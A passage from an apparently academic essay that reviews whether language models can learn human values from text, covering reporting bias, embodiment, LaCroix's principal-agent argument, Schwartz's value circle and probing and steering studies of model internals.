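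This version of the argument is much better than apxhard's because it applies only to particular words in which description and evaluation are hard to separate. It suggests that a purely biological vocabulary would miss distinctions people draw every day, since an account of drives, hormones and injuries might describe everything that happened at the king's court without mentioning that the king was cruel.

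### Which kinds of reduction survive

None of these arguments undermines the origin claim. Street's dilemma relies on a version of it, although she gives natural selection a large but not exclusive role and expects culture and reflection to explain much of the rest. The motivation claim also withstands them, provided its list of drives includes social ones. It is a claim about what motivates people, so the evidence that could refute it will come from psychology and neuroscience.

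The content claim is harder to defend. The pacifist and the volunteer share a drive for approval but hold opposed values, so those values cannot both be identical to the drive. This objection holds even if, as the example of water suggests, a value could be identical to a drive when the words differ in meaning. A defender would have to identify each value with something more specific, such as a drive together with everything a person has learned about when to act on it. Learning would then account for most of the difference between the two values.

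The justification claim, as stated in the first section, fails because nothing in biology supports the word "only". Wiggins gives good grounds for a weaker claim, that serving a need is often an excellent reason for valuing something. Even if that is true, there can also be good reasons to value honesty, music or political recognition that have nothing to do with keeping anyone alive.

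## What human text records about values and what it leaves out

A language model can learn a value from writing only if people have expressed it there in some form. Sometimes they state it openly, as when a bishop preaches that lying is a sin or a columnist calls a tax unfair. Often they just give reasons for what they did. A woman who turns down a promotion may write to her sister that in the new job she would never have seen her children, and the letter shows how she ranks family and money although it contains no moral words. Stories show the consequences of conduct, as when a man in a novel cheats his business partner and his friends stop visiting. Obituaries and reviews are full of praise and blame.

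All of this gives a model plenty of evidence about what people value. But evidence can be noisy or biased, and more text helps only with noise. Suppose each sentence in a collection hints at which of two things a community values more, and each hint is independently right 55 percent of the time. A single sentence is only slightly better than a coin flip, but the majority of 1,000 sentences will be right about 99.9 percent of the time. If the writers share a bias that makes each hint right only 45 percent of the time, the majority will almost certainly be wrong.

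### Reading values from single sentences

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, measured how much a computer can learn about values from one sentence at a time. They used 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos. Annotators had labelled these using a refined version of Schwartz's theory that has 19 values instead of ten. For example, the annotation guidelines label "We should be happy and satisfied with what we have" as humility. About half of the sentences express at least one value.

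The usual measure of success is the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that Yeste and Rosso trained on these sentences scored about 0.73 at detecting whether a sentence expressed any value, only modestly better than the score of about 0.67 a program would get by always answering yes. Identifying the particular values was much harder. The best system combined three trained models and reached an average F1 of 0.332 across the 19 values. General-purpose language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) reached at most 0.277, even when combined.

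These scores partly depend on the confidence threshold for marking a value as present. Most values are rare, so a model with a 50 percent threshold will miss many of them. When Yeste and Rosso lowered the threshold to about 30 percent, their simplest model's score rose from 0.282 to 0.315 without retraining. Values with a distinctive vocabulary, such as tradition and the protection of nature, were the easiest to detect.

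The surrounding text can also help a model identify the values in a sentence. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) varied the text given to a model for this task. A trained model scored 0.260 from the sentence alone, 0.285 with the rest of the document, and 0.314 when it also received two short passages from a handbook of value definitions. In one example, a minister argues that the country needs immigration to sustain its living standards. From the sentence alone, the model labelled this as caring. With the document and the definitions, it correctly labelled it as societal security. But the same two passages led it to add societal security to another sentence in the article, where the annotators had not.

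Language models that had no training on the task did worse, scoring at most 0.241. Giving them the full document lowered their scores when they didn't also have the handbook's definitions. The largest model had 123 billion parameters, and none was among the strongest models of 2026. Yeste and Rosso call these scores a lower bound because worked examples or better prompts might have raised them.

Arguments probably reveal values more clearly than news does, because people who argue usually give reasons. Someone who wants to ban human cloning because identical people would cause chaos evidently cares about social order. In *EAVIT*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested how well models identify the values in a public collection of such arguments. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored between 0.52 and 0.58 on its own, depending on the prompt. The score rose to 0.69 when a smaller trained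 model handled the clear cases first and GPT-4o judged only the doubtful ones.

Human readers also disagree about which value a text expresses, so no system could match all of them. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose one of Schwartz's ten values for each of 1,000 short Russian texts. The models chose the right value 68.3 percent of the time on average, and the best model did so 85.9 percent of the time. The right value was among a model's top three choices 89.2 percent of the time. The texts were relatively easy, because the researchers kept only those on which two other models had agreed, which was about a third of the candidates. Even so, two people who each chose one value for a text agreed only 62.4 percent of the time.

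In Schwartz's theory, values form a circle in which neighbours have compatible aims, and about half of the models' errors confused neighbours. Some errors went mostly in one direction. For example, universalism is concern for all people and for nature, while benevolence is concern for people one is close to. The models mistook universalism for benevolence in 29.5 percent of cases but made the opposite mistake in only 2.9 percent. As Chetvergov and colleagues point out, such a model could treat a demand for equal access as a matter of charity.

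Readers' own values also affect which values they see in a text. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly posts on the social network X expressed each of the 19 values. Everyone who rated one post about invisible disabilities saw concern for others in it, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. For eight of the values, how strongly raters held the value predicted whether they saw it in a post.

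The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters order the values identically and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Raters' agreement with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another rater | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| The same model, adjusted to each rater | 0.334 |

Epstein and colleagues warn that this measure is very strict. Most posts express few values, so a small change in one rating can move a value past many others in the ranking. The comparison between rows is more informative than the absolute numbers. A trained model can predict a typical reader's ratings better than another reader can, and it does better still when it is given a particular reader's answers to 25 calibration questions. This is good evidence that information about values can be recovered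 from text, but that information depends partly on who is reading.

### What writers omit and misreport

People seldom write down what every reader already knows. In 2013 Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called the resulting gap between text and the world reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", although breathing is far more common. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) explains that people write to communicate, and it is rarely worth telling a reader that somebody is breathing.

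Many of the things people care about most are so obvious that they rarely write about them. Someone who keeps a diary for forty years may never mention that she likes being able to breathe, unless she develops asthma. People tend to write about their needs when something goes wrong, as in accounts of famines, shipwrecks and illness. Ordinary decency is also under-reported. A local newspaper will cover a cashier who stole from the till but not the thirty honest ones.

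This loss can often be repaired. Textbooks and first-aid manuals state what novels leave out, and *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* reports that researchers overcame the problem for common sense by building large collections of obvious facts. A model can also infer an unstated preference if other sentences depend on it, as in the example of the hiking guide. It is most likely to miss preferences that never cause anyone trouble or surprise, since hardly any sentence depends on them. The same paper studies similar omissions in descriptions of pictures, and its title suggests that more data may not fix them.

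People also misreport what they do. In 1993 the sociologists Kirk Hadaway, Penny Long Marler and Mark Chaves compared how many Americans said they went to church each week with counts of those who came, and found that attendance was about half of what people claimed. These were answers to pollsters, but there is little reason to think people are more honest in memoirs or on social media. A model trained on such statements would overestimate how devout people are, though it would learn correctly that many of them think they ought to go to church.

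People sometimes write things that look worse by today's standards than what they do. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to the same places, more than 90 percent of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. The comparison is imperfect because the person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the desk, and a white professor accompanied the couple. But it suggests that people write what they expect others to approve of, which in that time and place was worse than what they did. Other texts can partly correct misleading self-descriptions, because people are often happy to describe one another's misconduct. Court records and letters about a neighbour may be more accurate than the neighbour's autobiography.

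Some people also write far more than others. The Pew Research Center found in 2019 that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter produced 80 percent of the tweets by American adults. Hundreds of millions of adults can't read or write at all, so their values enter the written record only if someone else describes them.

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues looked for the effects of this imbalance by giving a GPT model questions from the World Values Survey and comparing its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The further a country's culture was from that of the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70. That model is now several generations old, and in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that small differences in how a survey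 presents its questions can change newer models' apparent cultural leanings. A model's survey answers are therefore weaker evidence about its training text than they seemed in 2023. Post-training could also have produced some of the American leaning, because companies choose who rates the answers. Such unequal authorship very likely still has some effect.

Research on reading values from text has the same gap. Epstein and colleagues recruited only Americans, and Yeste and Rosso used sentences originally written in nine languages, none of them native to East Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. If annotators from one region share a way of reading posts, a model trained to agree with them will learn it too.

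### Ideas that spread well

Even if everyone wrote the same amount, some ideas would appear in more text because people copy and repeat them more. An order of monks that values silence will produce fewer pages than a church that tells its members to preach. A model trained on both may learn much more about preaching, regardless of which way of life is better for its followers.

Kulveit raised this worry in his exchange with Millidge. He compared the mind to a rider on an elephant, where the rider is the conscious part that narrates and justifies, and the elephant is everything else. The rider keeps track of social rules and what other people say. Kulveit argued that an AI system that learns only from what riders write will acquire mostly social norms and ideas that people readily repeat, and these may differ from what whole human beings want. More speculatively, he also feared that a superhuman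 system trained on such ideas could amplify them and start an unpredictable evolutionary process among them.

There is some evidence that moral language spreads for reasons other than its merit. In 2017 William Brady and colleagues analysed more than half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. But in 2021 Jason Burton and colleagues found that the effect was inconsistent across other collections of tweets. They also showed that the same kind of analysis could produce an apparent effect for a meaningless measure, the number of Xs, Ys and Zs in a tweet. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. Developers of language models can reduce the overrepresentation of widely shared messages by deleting duplicates from the training text, but this does not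 remove messages that make the same point in different words.

Millidge, who thinks human values are largely abstract concepts that people learn through language, saw a possible advantage in AI systems learning from what people say rather than what they do. A father who loses his temper with his children may write that evening that he wishes he had been patient. A system that learned from what he wrote would learn that he values patience, instead of learning to shout by copying his behavior. Millidge noted that many people, if asked, want to rely less on instinct and habit and more on explicit plans.

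Kulveit considered this weak evidence. He guessed that many people, including some of the cleverest, would prefer to be more spontaneous and more in touch with their bodies. Millidge accepted that he did not know whether the preference for planning would persist after reflection. He also expected methods based on this preference to apply only to AI systems of the near future, not to systems that had greatly improved themselves.

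Millidge's answer is persuasive for people who fall short of their own standards, because we would want a model to learn those standards. It does not help with LaPiere's hotel owners, whose words were worse than their conduct. It also only partly answers Kulveit, since the ideas that spread most widely need not be the ones people would endorse on reflection. Human text includes both a letter in which a man regrets shouting and a slogan he repeated because his friends had, but the letter is better evidence of his values.

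### Whether words can replace bodily experience

Philosophers have long asked whether someone who lacks a sense can learn from other people what that sense reveals. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested this in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019). They asked 20 people who had been blind from birth, and two groups of sighted people, to sort animals by shape, skin texture and colour, and to rank them by size. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially about everything except colour.

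This is odd, because colour was the feature sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Their mistakes suggested that they reasoned from each animal's kind and habitat. They thought, for instance, that bats have the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. In a later study, Kim, Bedny and others found that blind people understand very well how colour works. They know that two stop signs are likely to be the same colour while two cars may not be, and can explain why.

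People can learn a great deal from language about a kind of experience they have never had, but they learn general patterns better than isolated facts. This is fairly encouraging for learning values from text, because much of what matters about a value is how it connects with other things. For example, a reader can work out that people who value privacy will resent a neighbour who watches them through binoculars, even if no book mentions binoculars. The pattern is less encouraging for learning local customs that can't be inferred from anything else, such as which gift is an insult.

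Pain is a closer comparison because it is a drive as well as a sensation. A few people are born unable to feel it. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer asked such patients to judge how much pain other people would feel. The patients' ratings of painful situations described in words did not differ from other people's, and they recognised pain in faces about as well. But when they watched videos of injuries in which the victim showed no reaction, they gave lower and more variable ratings and felt less distress themselves. Patients with more emotional empathy rated other people's pain higher, but there was no such relationship among people who could feel pain.

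One can therefore know which events hurt people without ever having been hurt. However, the patients seemed to depend on the victim's reaction or on their own concern for others, whereas a person who has burned a hand winces at the sight of a hand on a stove before anyone screams. A language model may be in a relatively good position to know which events hurt people, because it is usually given descriptions of injuries. But it has no evolved social drives to make it concerned for others, and accurate estimates of pain would not show that it had acquired this concern in another way.

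Both groups have bodies. Blind people can feel an animal's fur, and people who cannot feel pain still know hunger and grief. Their cases show that words can make up for one missing sense, which is much less than making up for all of them.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), published in Nature Human Behaviour, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared language models with people. They took about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two studies, one with 829 participants and one with 3,500, and asked the models for the same ratings. Some ratings covered features that don't depend directly on the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Others covered how strongly people experience it through sight, touch, smell or sensations inside the body, and how much they act on it with their hands, mouth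 or legs.

The models resembled people most on features that did not depend on the senses, less on sensory features, and least on those involving movement. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on features related to vision, which suggests that at least part of the gap came from the training data rather than the words being rated. Pleasantness was among the features that text conveyed well, and it matters more for values than how people move when they deal with something. The models in the study, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are old, and many newer ones learn from images as well as text. A picture of a meal doesn't make a model hungry, so a model learns much more from images about how things look than about needs.

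These results are evidence against the idea that a model must have a body to learn what people value, but a model without one might still misjudge particular cases. For example, it might correctly describe exhaustion as unpleasant but underestimate how much a night nurse would give up for an hour's sleep.

### Why language may be necessary but not enough

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that agents cannot robustly align their values without linguistic communication. He treats AI alignment as an example of what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent. When an owner hires a manager, for example, the manager may know things about his own abilities that the owner doesn't, do things she cannot see, or misstate facts that no court could check.

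LaCroix argues that such gaps in information are the real source of the problem. In one standard economic model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes him act exactly as she would, even if he wants something else, so a conflict of values is not enough to cause trouble. Trouble can also arise without a conflict. Suppose one player chooses a number, another has to guess it, and both get paid only if the guess is right. They want the same thing, but the guesser will usually fail because he doesn't know the number. LaCroix concludes that aligning values requires a way to pass on information, and that complex values require a system as flexible as language, in which people can combine words to specify almost anything.

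LaCroix then considers whether an AI system could learn values by watching people instead. The same behavior can have many motives. A man who eats salad every day may love it, be on a diet or be short of money, and asking him is quicker and more reliable than watching him for a year. LaCroix adds that adults pass on subtle norms to children largely by talking, which fits Carruthers's evidence that children can acquire attitudes from statements alone. He requires language only for complex values and allows that simpler signals can align simple ones, so an infant's attachment to its mother, which needs no language, doesn't contradict his view.

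The weakest part of LaCroix's argument is the claim that conflicting values cause no problem when information is complete. A contract controls an agent only if the principal can reward or punish him. A shopkeeper who knows exactly what a burglar intends can still lose her stock if she has no lock and no police. LaCroix concedes that the economic model is an idealisation, and this objection doesn't refute his main claim, since a principal who could enforce any contract would still have to convey what she wanted. But better communication might not be enough to control a very powerful AI system that had different aims.

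LaCroix says explicitly that language is insufficient for aligning values. People who share a language often disagree about values. Two brothers, for example, may understand each other's views on their father's will perfectly and still go to court. LaCroix rejects the claim that a model can acquire human values just by reading, which is much stronger than his own. He thinks language models have learned which words follow which without learning what the words mean, and that they give no grounds for optimism about alignment.

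That verdict on the models seems too harsh. Chetvergov and colleagues found that models usually put the right value among their first three choices, which is hard to explain if they have no grasp of value words. LaCroix himself allows that a merely functional understanding could be enough to solve some alignment problems. He adds that a future model that was better aligned because it understood language would support his claim. This is fair, but it means a successful language model could never count against his claim. A counterexample would have to be a system that came to share complex human values without any language.

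LaCroix's argument also implies that training text is limited even if it is complete and honest. In his account, communication involves a sender and a receiver, who can correct misunderstandings in conversation. If a woman says that she wants a fair divorce settlement, her lawyer can ask whether she means an equal split or one that reflects who gave up a career. A model that has only read her old letters has to guess. She may have written most of them while she was happily married, and LaCroix notes that pretraining cannot keep up with values that change afterwards.

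## Whether language models reproduce the structure of human values

A language model may reproduce how people's values generally fit together even if it can't reliably predict what one woman means by a fair divorce settlement. For example, someone who cares a lot about tradition probably cares less than average about novelty. Psychologists have measured such patterns in many countries, so researchers can check whether language models reproduce them. Most of these checks use Schwartz's theory.

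### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz arranges his ten basic values in a circle. The table below lists them in order around the circle, where the last value is next to the first. The definitions roughly follow *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl, 2023).

| Value | What it aims at |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
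| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Achievement | Success by socially accepted standards |
| Power | Control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's family and society |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

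Values next to each other on the circle have compatible aims, so one action can often serve both. For example, a climber who tries a new route gets both excitement and pleasure. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. If she gives up a steady job to climb full time, she gains stimulation but loses security. Compatibility decreases gradually with distance around the circle, so psychologists can divide the circle as finely as they like. This is why the refined version of the theory can have 19 values. The theory predicts the order of the values but not the exact distances between them.

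The circle also contains two broader oppositions. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Self-enhancement (achievement and power) lies opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism falls between openness and self-enhancement.

Schwartz derives these values from three requirements, and only one of them, biological needs, is bodily. He traces hedonism to those needs and the pleasure of satisfying them, and stimulation to the organism's need for variety. Conformity and tradition come from social coordination and group survival, since a group will soon break up if its members act on every impulse. Some values, including security and benevolence, have both bodily and social roots. So even if the theory is entirely right, it only partly supports the claim that values come from bodily needs.

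### How questionnaires produce the circle

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) describes how psychologists obtain the circle. A common questionnaire has 57 short portraits of imaginary people, three for each of the 19 values. One portrait is of someone who finds it important to take care of people they are close to. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

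Some people give high ratings to every value, so researchers subtract each respondent's average rating from their individual ratings. Suppose Anna rates security at 5 and her average is 5.5, while Boris rates it at 4 and his average is 3. Anna's adjusted score is −0.5 and Boris's is +1. Boris gives security more weight relative to his other values, although Anna gave it the higher rating.

The researchers then calculate how strongly each pair of values correlates across respondents. A program places the values on a flat map so that those with high correlations are close together and those with negative correlations are far apart. With human answers, the values form a rough circle in the order the theory predicts.

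The adjustment produces some of the apparent conflict. Each person's adjusted scores add up to zero, so a high score on one value lowers the scores on others. If there are k values and they all vary equally, the average correlation between two different values is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.11 for ten values and −0.06 for 19. But this effect is small and doesn't determine which values end up opposite each other, so the order of the circle still reflects something about the respondents.

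The order of the values replicates well. Rozen and colleagues report that psychologists have tested the theory in nearly 100 countries, and their human comparison data come from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. People in different societies also tend to rank the values similarly, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. The boundaries between neighbouring values are less reliable. In 2008 Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz himself found that a shorter questionnaire, which the European Social Survey had used in 20 countries, could distinguish only seven values, so they had to merge power with achievement, tradition with conformity, and benevolence with universalism.

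The circle describes differences between people. One person's answers to one questionnaire can't produce a correlation, and neither can a model that gives the same answers every time. To look for the circle in a model's answers, researchers first have to make the model answer in the roles of many different people.

### Early tests on models

Fischer and colleagues avoided this problem by studying text instead of ratings. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model then used in ChatGPT, to elaborate on each of the 57 portraits, on short definitions of the values, and on the bare names of the values. They then counted words from a dictionary of 1,068 terms that psychologists had linked to particular values, such as "danger" and "threat" for security. About 42 percent of the value words in a typical text belonged to the value in the prompt, compared with the 10 percent expected if the words were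 spread evenly over the ten values.

They also made maps of the values from these word counts and compared them with Schwartz's circle. The similarity score is 1 for a perfect match, and researchers usually want at least 0.85. The maps scored between 0.92 and 0.93 overall, with 0.83 to 0.92 on the first of the two dimensions but only 0.41 to 0.53 on the second. Universalism had moved close to conformity and security, perhaps because all three involve society, and self-direction had changed places with hedonism.

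The experiment shows that the model stayed on the subject. A paragraph about safety, written on request, is little evidence of whether the writer cares about safety or would give up excitement for it.

In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) looked for a value in models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent pieces of text. They used pairs of short scenarios that people had ranked by pleasantness. In one pair, somebody buys a toothbrush with soft bristles in one scenario and a toothbrush that hurts the gums in the other. They calculated the difference between the embeddings in each pair, then used a standard statistical method to find the single direction in which these differences varied most. They used the human rankings only to decide which end of this direction was the pleasant one.

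With an OpenAI embedding model, this direction identified the more pleasant scenario 73.7 percent of the time, compared with 74.6 percent for BERT-large, an older model trained on thousands of the human rankings. So the OpenAI model represented something close to pleasantness without any training on this task. However, the scenarios came from a collection designed to differ in pleasantness, which made pleasantness more likely to be the main source of variation. The result also covers only one quantity, so it doesn't show whether a model represents values as compatible or in conflict.

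Rozen and colleagues tested those relations directly. They gave the 57-item questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, 300 times for each of five prompts. The basic prompt contained only the instructions. Three others asked the model to answer as somebody with a given name, as somebody of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby, or as a character the model had made up. The fifth, which they call a value anchor, asked it to answer as a person with a particular priority, such as "obeying all rules and laws". They then measured how far the resulting map was from the human one, with 0 meaning a perfect match.

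| Prompt | Distance from the human map, across models and settings |
|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Name | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Invented character | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10 to 0.23 |

The models matched the human ranking of values much more easily than the circle. Under most prompts, the correlation between a model's average ranking and the human one was above 0.8. But with the basic prompt, the models either gave nearly identical answers each time or gave inconsistent answers to questions about the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that one cannot treat a model prompted this way as an individual with coherent priorities.

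The success of the value anchor has a simple explanation. When a model answered as somebody who cares about one value, it gave that value the highest score, its neighbours fairly high scores, and the values opposite it the lowest. Plotted around the circle, the scores of most models roughly followed a wave:

score of a value = cos(angle between that value and the anchor)

If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, two values separated by an angle d have a correlation of cos d. In this idealised case, neighbours among 19 evenly spaced values correlate at 0.95, values a quarter of the way around at 0, and opposites at −1. The researchers supplied a population whose priorities covered the whole circle, and the model had to infer what else a person with each priority would care about. That is still an achievement, since the prompt named only one priority.

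### Values inside the network

More recent studies examine what happens inside a model when it expresses a value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) draws its main evidence from Qwen and Llama models. The researchers collected 26,334 questions that real users had asked chatbots and that touched on Schwartz's values. The models answered each question twice, once without special instructions and once after being told to hold a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value.

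A model's internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers. Han and colleagues averaged this activity over the answers that expressed a value and subtracted the average over the other answers:

value direction = average activity with the value − average activity without it

The researchers could then add a multiple of this direction to the model's activity while it was answering, a technique known as steering. In one Qwen model, steering raised scores for the target value on the six-point questionnaire by an average of 1.86 points when the directions came from answers given without instructions, and by 2.44 points when they came from instructed answers. Directions obtained from English text also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. A model may still express different priorities in different languages. *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (Cahyawijaya,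 Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to map how such priorities vary across 25 languages.

The circle appeared in these directions too. For each of the ten values, Han and colleagues took the part that the instructed and uninstructed directions shared, and projected these shared parts onto a plane. The four broad groups of values matched Schwartz's arrangement fairly well, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. The match for the ten separate values was better than chance. The unshared parts showed no circle. Individual neurons in the network also responded to broad themes. For example, some neurons linked to security responded to institutional risk and safety in general.

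This is stronger evidence than questionnaire answers, because the researchers could change what the model expressed by changing its internal activity. But Schwartz's theory may have influenced the measurement, because GPT-4o-mini decided which answers expressed which of his values. If it often found both benevolence and universalism in the same answers, the directions for those two values would come partly from the same material and would be similar for that reason alone. Han and colleagues checked its labels against human judgements, which makes plain mistakes less likely but doesn't remove this problem, since human judges may see the same overlap.

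In *BACH-V* (January 2026), Zhang, Kang and colleagues used a different set of values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. They wanted to know whether a model connects the abstract idea of a value with particular events. For each value, they trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity how relevant the value is to what the model is reading. They trained the probes only on general statements about the values and on unrelated sentences.

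They then applied the probes to stories. In one, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering its faded entries. The word "curiosity" never appears, but a good probe for curiosity should still respond to the story. In all six models, probes responded more strongly to stories about their own value than to stories about the other nine. The probes also detected the values in written reasoning about decisions.

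Steering with the same directions changed whether the models judged that an event involved a value and which of two actions they would choose, but not their judgements about general statements. Zhang, Kang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts act as stable anchors. Another possible explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that steering had little room to change the answers about general statements because the models were already almost certain about most of them. For events and decisions, the researchers had removed the clear cases and kept those where the model was undecided.

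Two of the values in the study, satiety and rest, are close to bodily needs. The models had distinct representations of both although they have never eaten or been tired, so a model can learn from text the part these states play in human life. This agrees with the evidence that people who cannot feel pain still know which events hurt. The study doesn't test Schwartz's circle.

### Simulated people and real people

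*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, May 2026) returned to questionnaires, with seven models and more than five million questions. It told the models to imagine being a person who greatly values, for example, power, and included Schwartz's description of that value. Every model's answers arranged the values in a circle. The circles scored from 71 to 88 for their match with the human map, where 100 is perfect. Larger models did not consistently score higher.

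The composition of the simulated population also affected the results. Earlier research had found that up to 53 percent of people have no single dominant value. Yehudai and colleagues represented these people with a model given no value instruction, and weighted the rest by how common each dominant value is. This raised the average score modestly, from 79.4 with all ten values weighted equally to 82.8.

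The simulated people also answered questionnaires about charity, helpfulness, personality and everyday habits, to test whether their values went with the behaviour one would expect. The pattern of correlations between values and behaviour resembled the human pattern, with an average correlation of about 0.59. The models therefore reproduced some of the links between values and behaviour, such as charitable giving, as well as links among the values themselves, such as the one between tradition and conformity. However, all of this behaviour was reported in answers to questions, which doesn't establish what a model does when it acts on its own. The next section covers that.

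Reproducing the circle is less impressive because the instructions describe the values. If a prompt describes a person who wants "control or dominance over people", a model can easily predict that this person will care less about equality. It can also portray that person convincingly without holding the same values.

The largest comparison with real people was much less favorable to the models. For *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models in September 2026 and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They scored both sets of answers on Schwartz's ten values, treated each person or model as a point in ten-dimensional space, and measured distances from the human average.

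| | Average distance from the human average |
|---|---|
| People | 0.53 |
| Open models | 0.75 |
| Closed models | 0.98 |

The figures for models come from the roughly 22 leading models that the researchers describe individually. Closed models, which companies offer only as a service, include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5. The models' answers also varied little, and in about half of the cases, a single model's answers varied less than those of any national group in the survey. The closed models most often resembled a human profile that combines a strong liking for novelty, power and independence. Only about a tenth of respondents fit this profile.

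Zhang, Chen and colleagues think both the training text and post-training contribute to this. They compared models before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training, and found that tuning made the models' answers more uniform and shifted their position. The direction of the shift depended on the developer, with Qwen models moving towards the human average and early Llama models moving away from it. Some of the distance may also reflect the cultural skew of the training text, but that would not explain the shift after tuning.

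In these results, power is among the three most important values for the average person, whereas people in most societies rank it near the bottom in Schwartz's own surveys. The scores converted from the World Values Survey may therefore measure something different from his questionnaires, which is a reason for caution about the exact distances. The finding that models' answers are unusually uniform is easier to trust because it depends less on what each score means.

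This result is compatible with the circle, because a model can reproduce how values go together across the whole population and still give answers from one small and unusual part of the human range when it isn't told whom to imitate. Matching the structure of human values is therefore poor evidence that a model shares the values of any particular group of people.

### Correct answers without understanding

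A critic can accept all these measurements and still deny that the models understand values. In *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) distinguish two ways a system can conform to human values. Weak alignment means giving acceptable answers in common situations. Strong alignment requires the system to understand what the values are, reason about what people intend, and predict what actions will cause. They argue that only a system with all these abilities will notice when a value is at risk in an unfamiliar situation.

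They illustrated the difference with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in 2023 and 2024. All three could explain why, for Immanuel Kant, using a person merely as a means is an affront to that person's dignity. The researchers then described a rich family whose picnic canopy is missing one of its four poles. The family asks its two servants to take turns holding up the corner, and the researchers asked the chatbots how often the men should swap. ChatGPT and Copilot proposed a timetable, and neither remarked that the family was using a man as a pole. Gemini gave a timetable on one occasion and objected on others, once explicitly mentioning dignity.

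Khamassi and colleagues explain such failures with a version of John Searle's Chinese room. In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book, and people outside believe he understands the language. In the new version, the man has only a dictionary that lists how likely each word is to follow the words before it, so he could define dignity well without being able to recognise an insult.

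The experiments are weaker than the argument. The models are several generations old, and only four scenarios involved an implicit value. One, about fish that thawed during a power cut and refroze, tests whether a model keeps track of facts more than whether it understands a value. The picnic scenario is also debatable, because hotels pay staff to hold umbrellas over guests, and many people would probably answer the question about timing without objecting. We would need people's answers to the same questions to know whether the models did worse than humans.

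*BACH-V* offers the best reply to Khamassi and colleagues, although it doesn't mention them. A probe trained on general statements about curiosity also responded to children reading an old diary, and changing the model's activity along the probe's direction altered which action the model preferred. Neither should happen if a model had only memorised which words follow "curiosity". These results indicate that the models had a reusable representation of curiosity that connected definitions, events and choices. The man with the dictionary has no obvious equivalent, though a defender could say that a large enough dictionary would have to contain one implicitly.

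The reply doesn't establish strong alignment. A model's representation of dignity might influence its choices when researchers amplify it, yet stay inactive in the picnic case. The probes also don't test whether the model can work out what the family intends. But Khamassi and colleagues define understanding by what a system can do, and say it need not work the way it does in humans. Better models could therefore meet their conditions, and later experiments can test whether they do. No probe or steering experiment can answer the separate objection that understanding dignity requires having been humiliated.

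### Why a model might recover the circle

Language models have no body or childhood, yet they learned from human text the same circular structure of values that decades of surveys found. There are at least three possible explanations, and only one would support Schwartz's theory of human nature.

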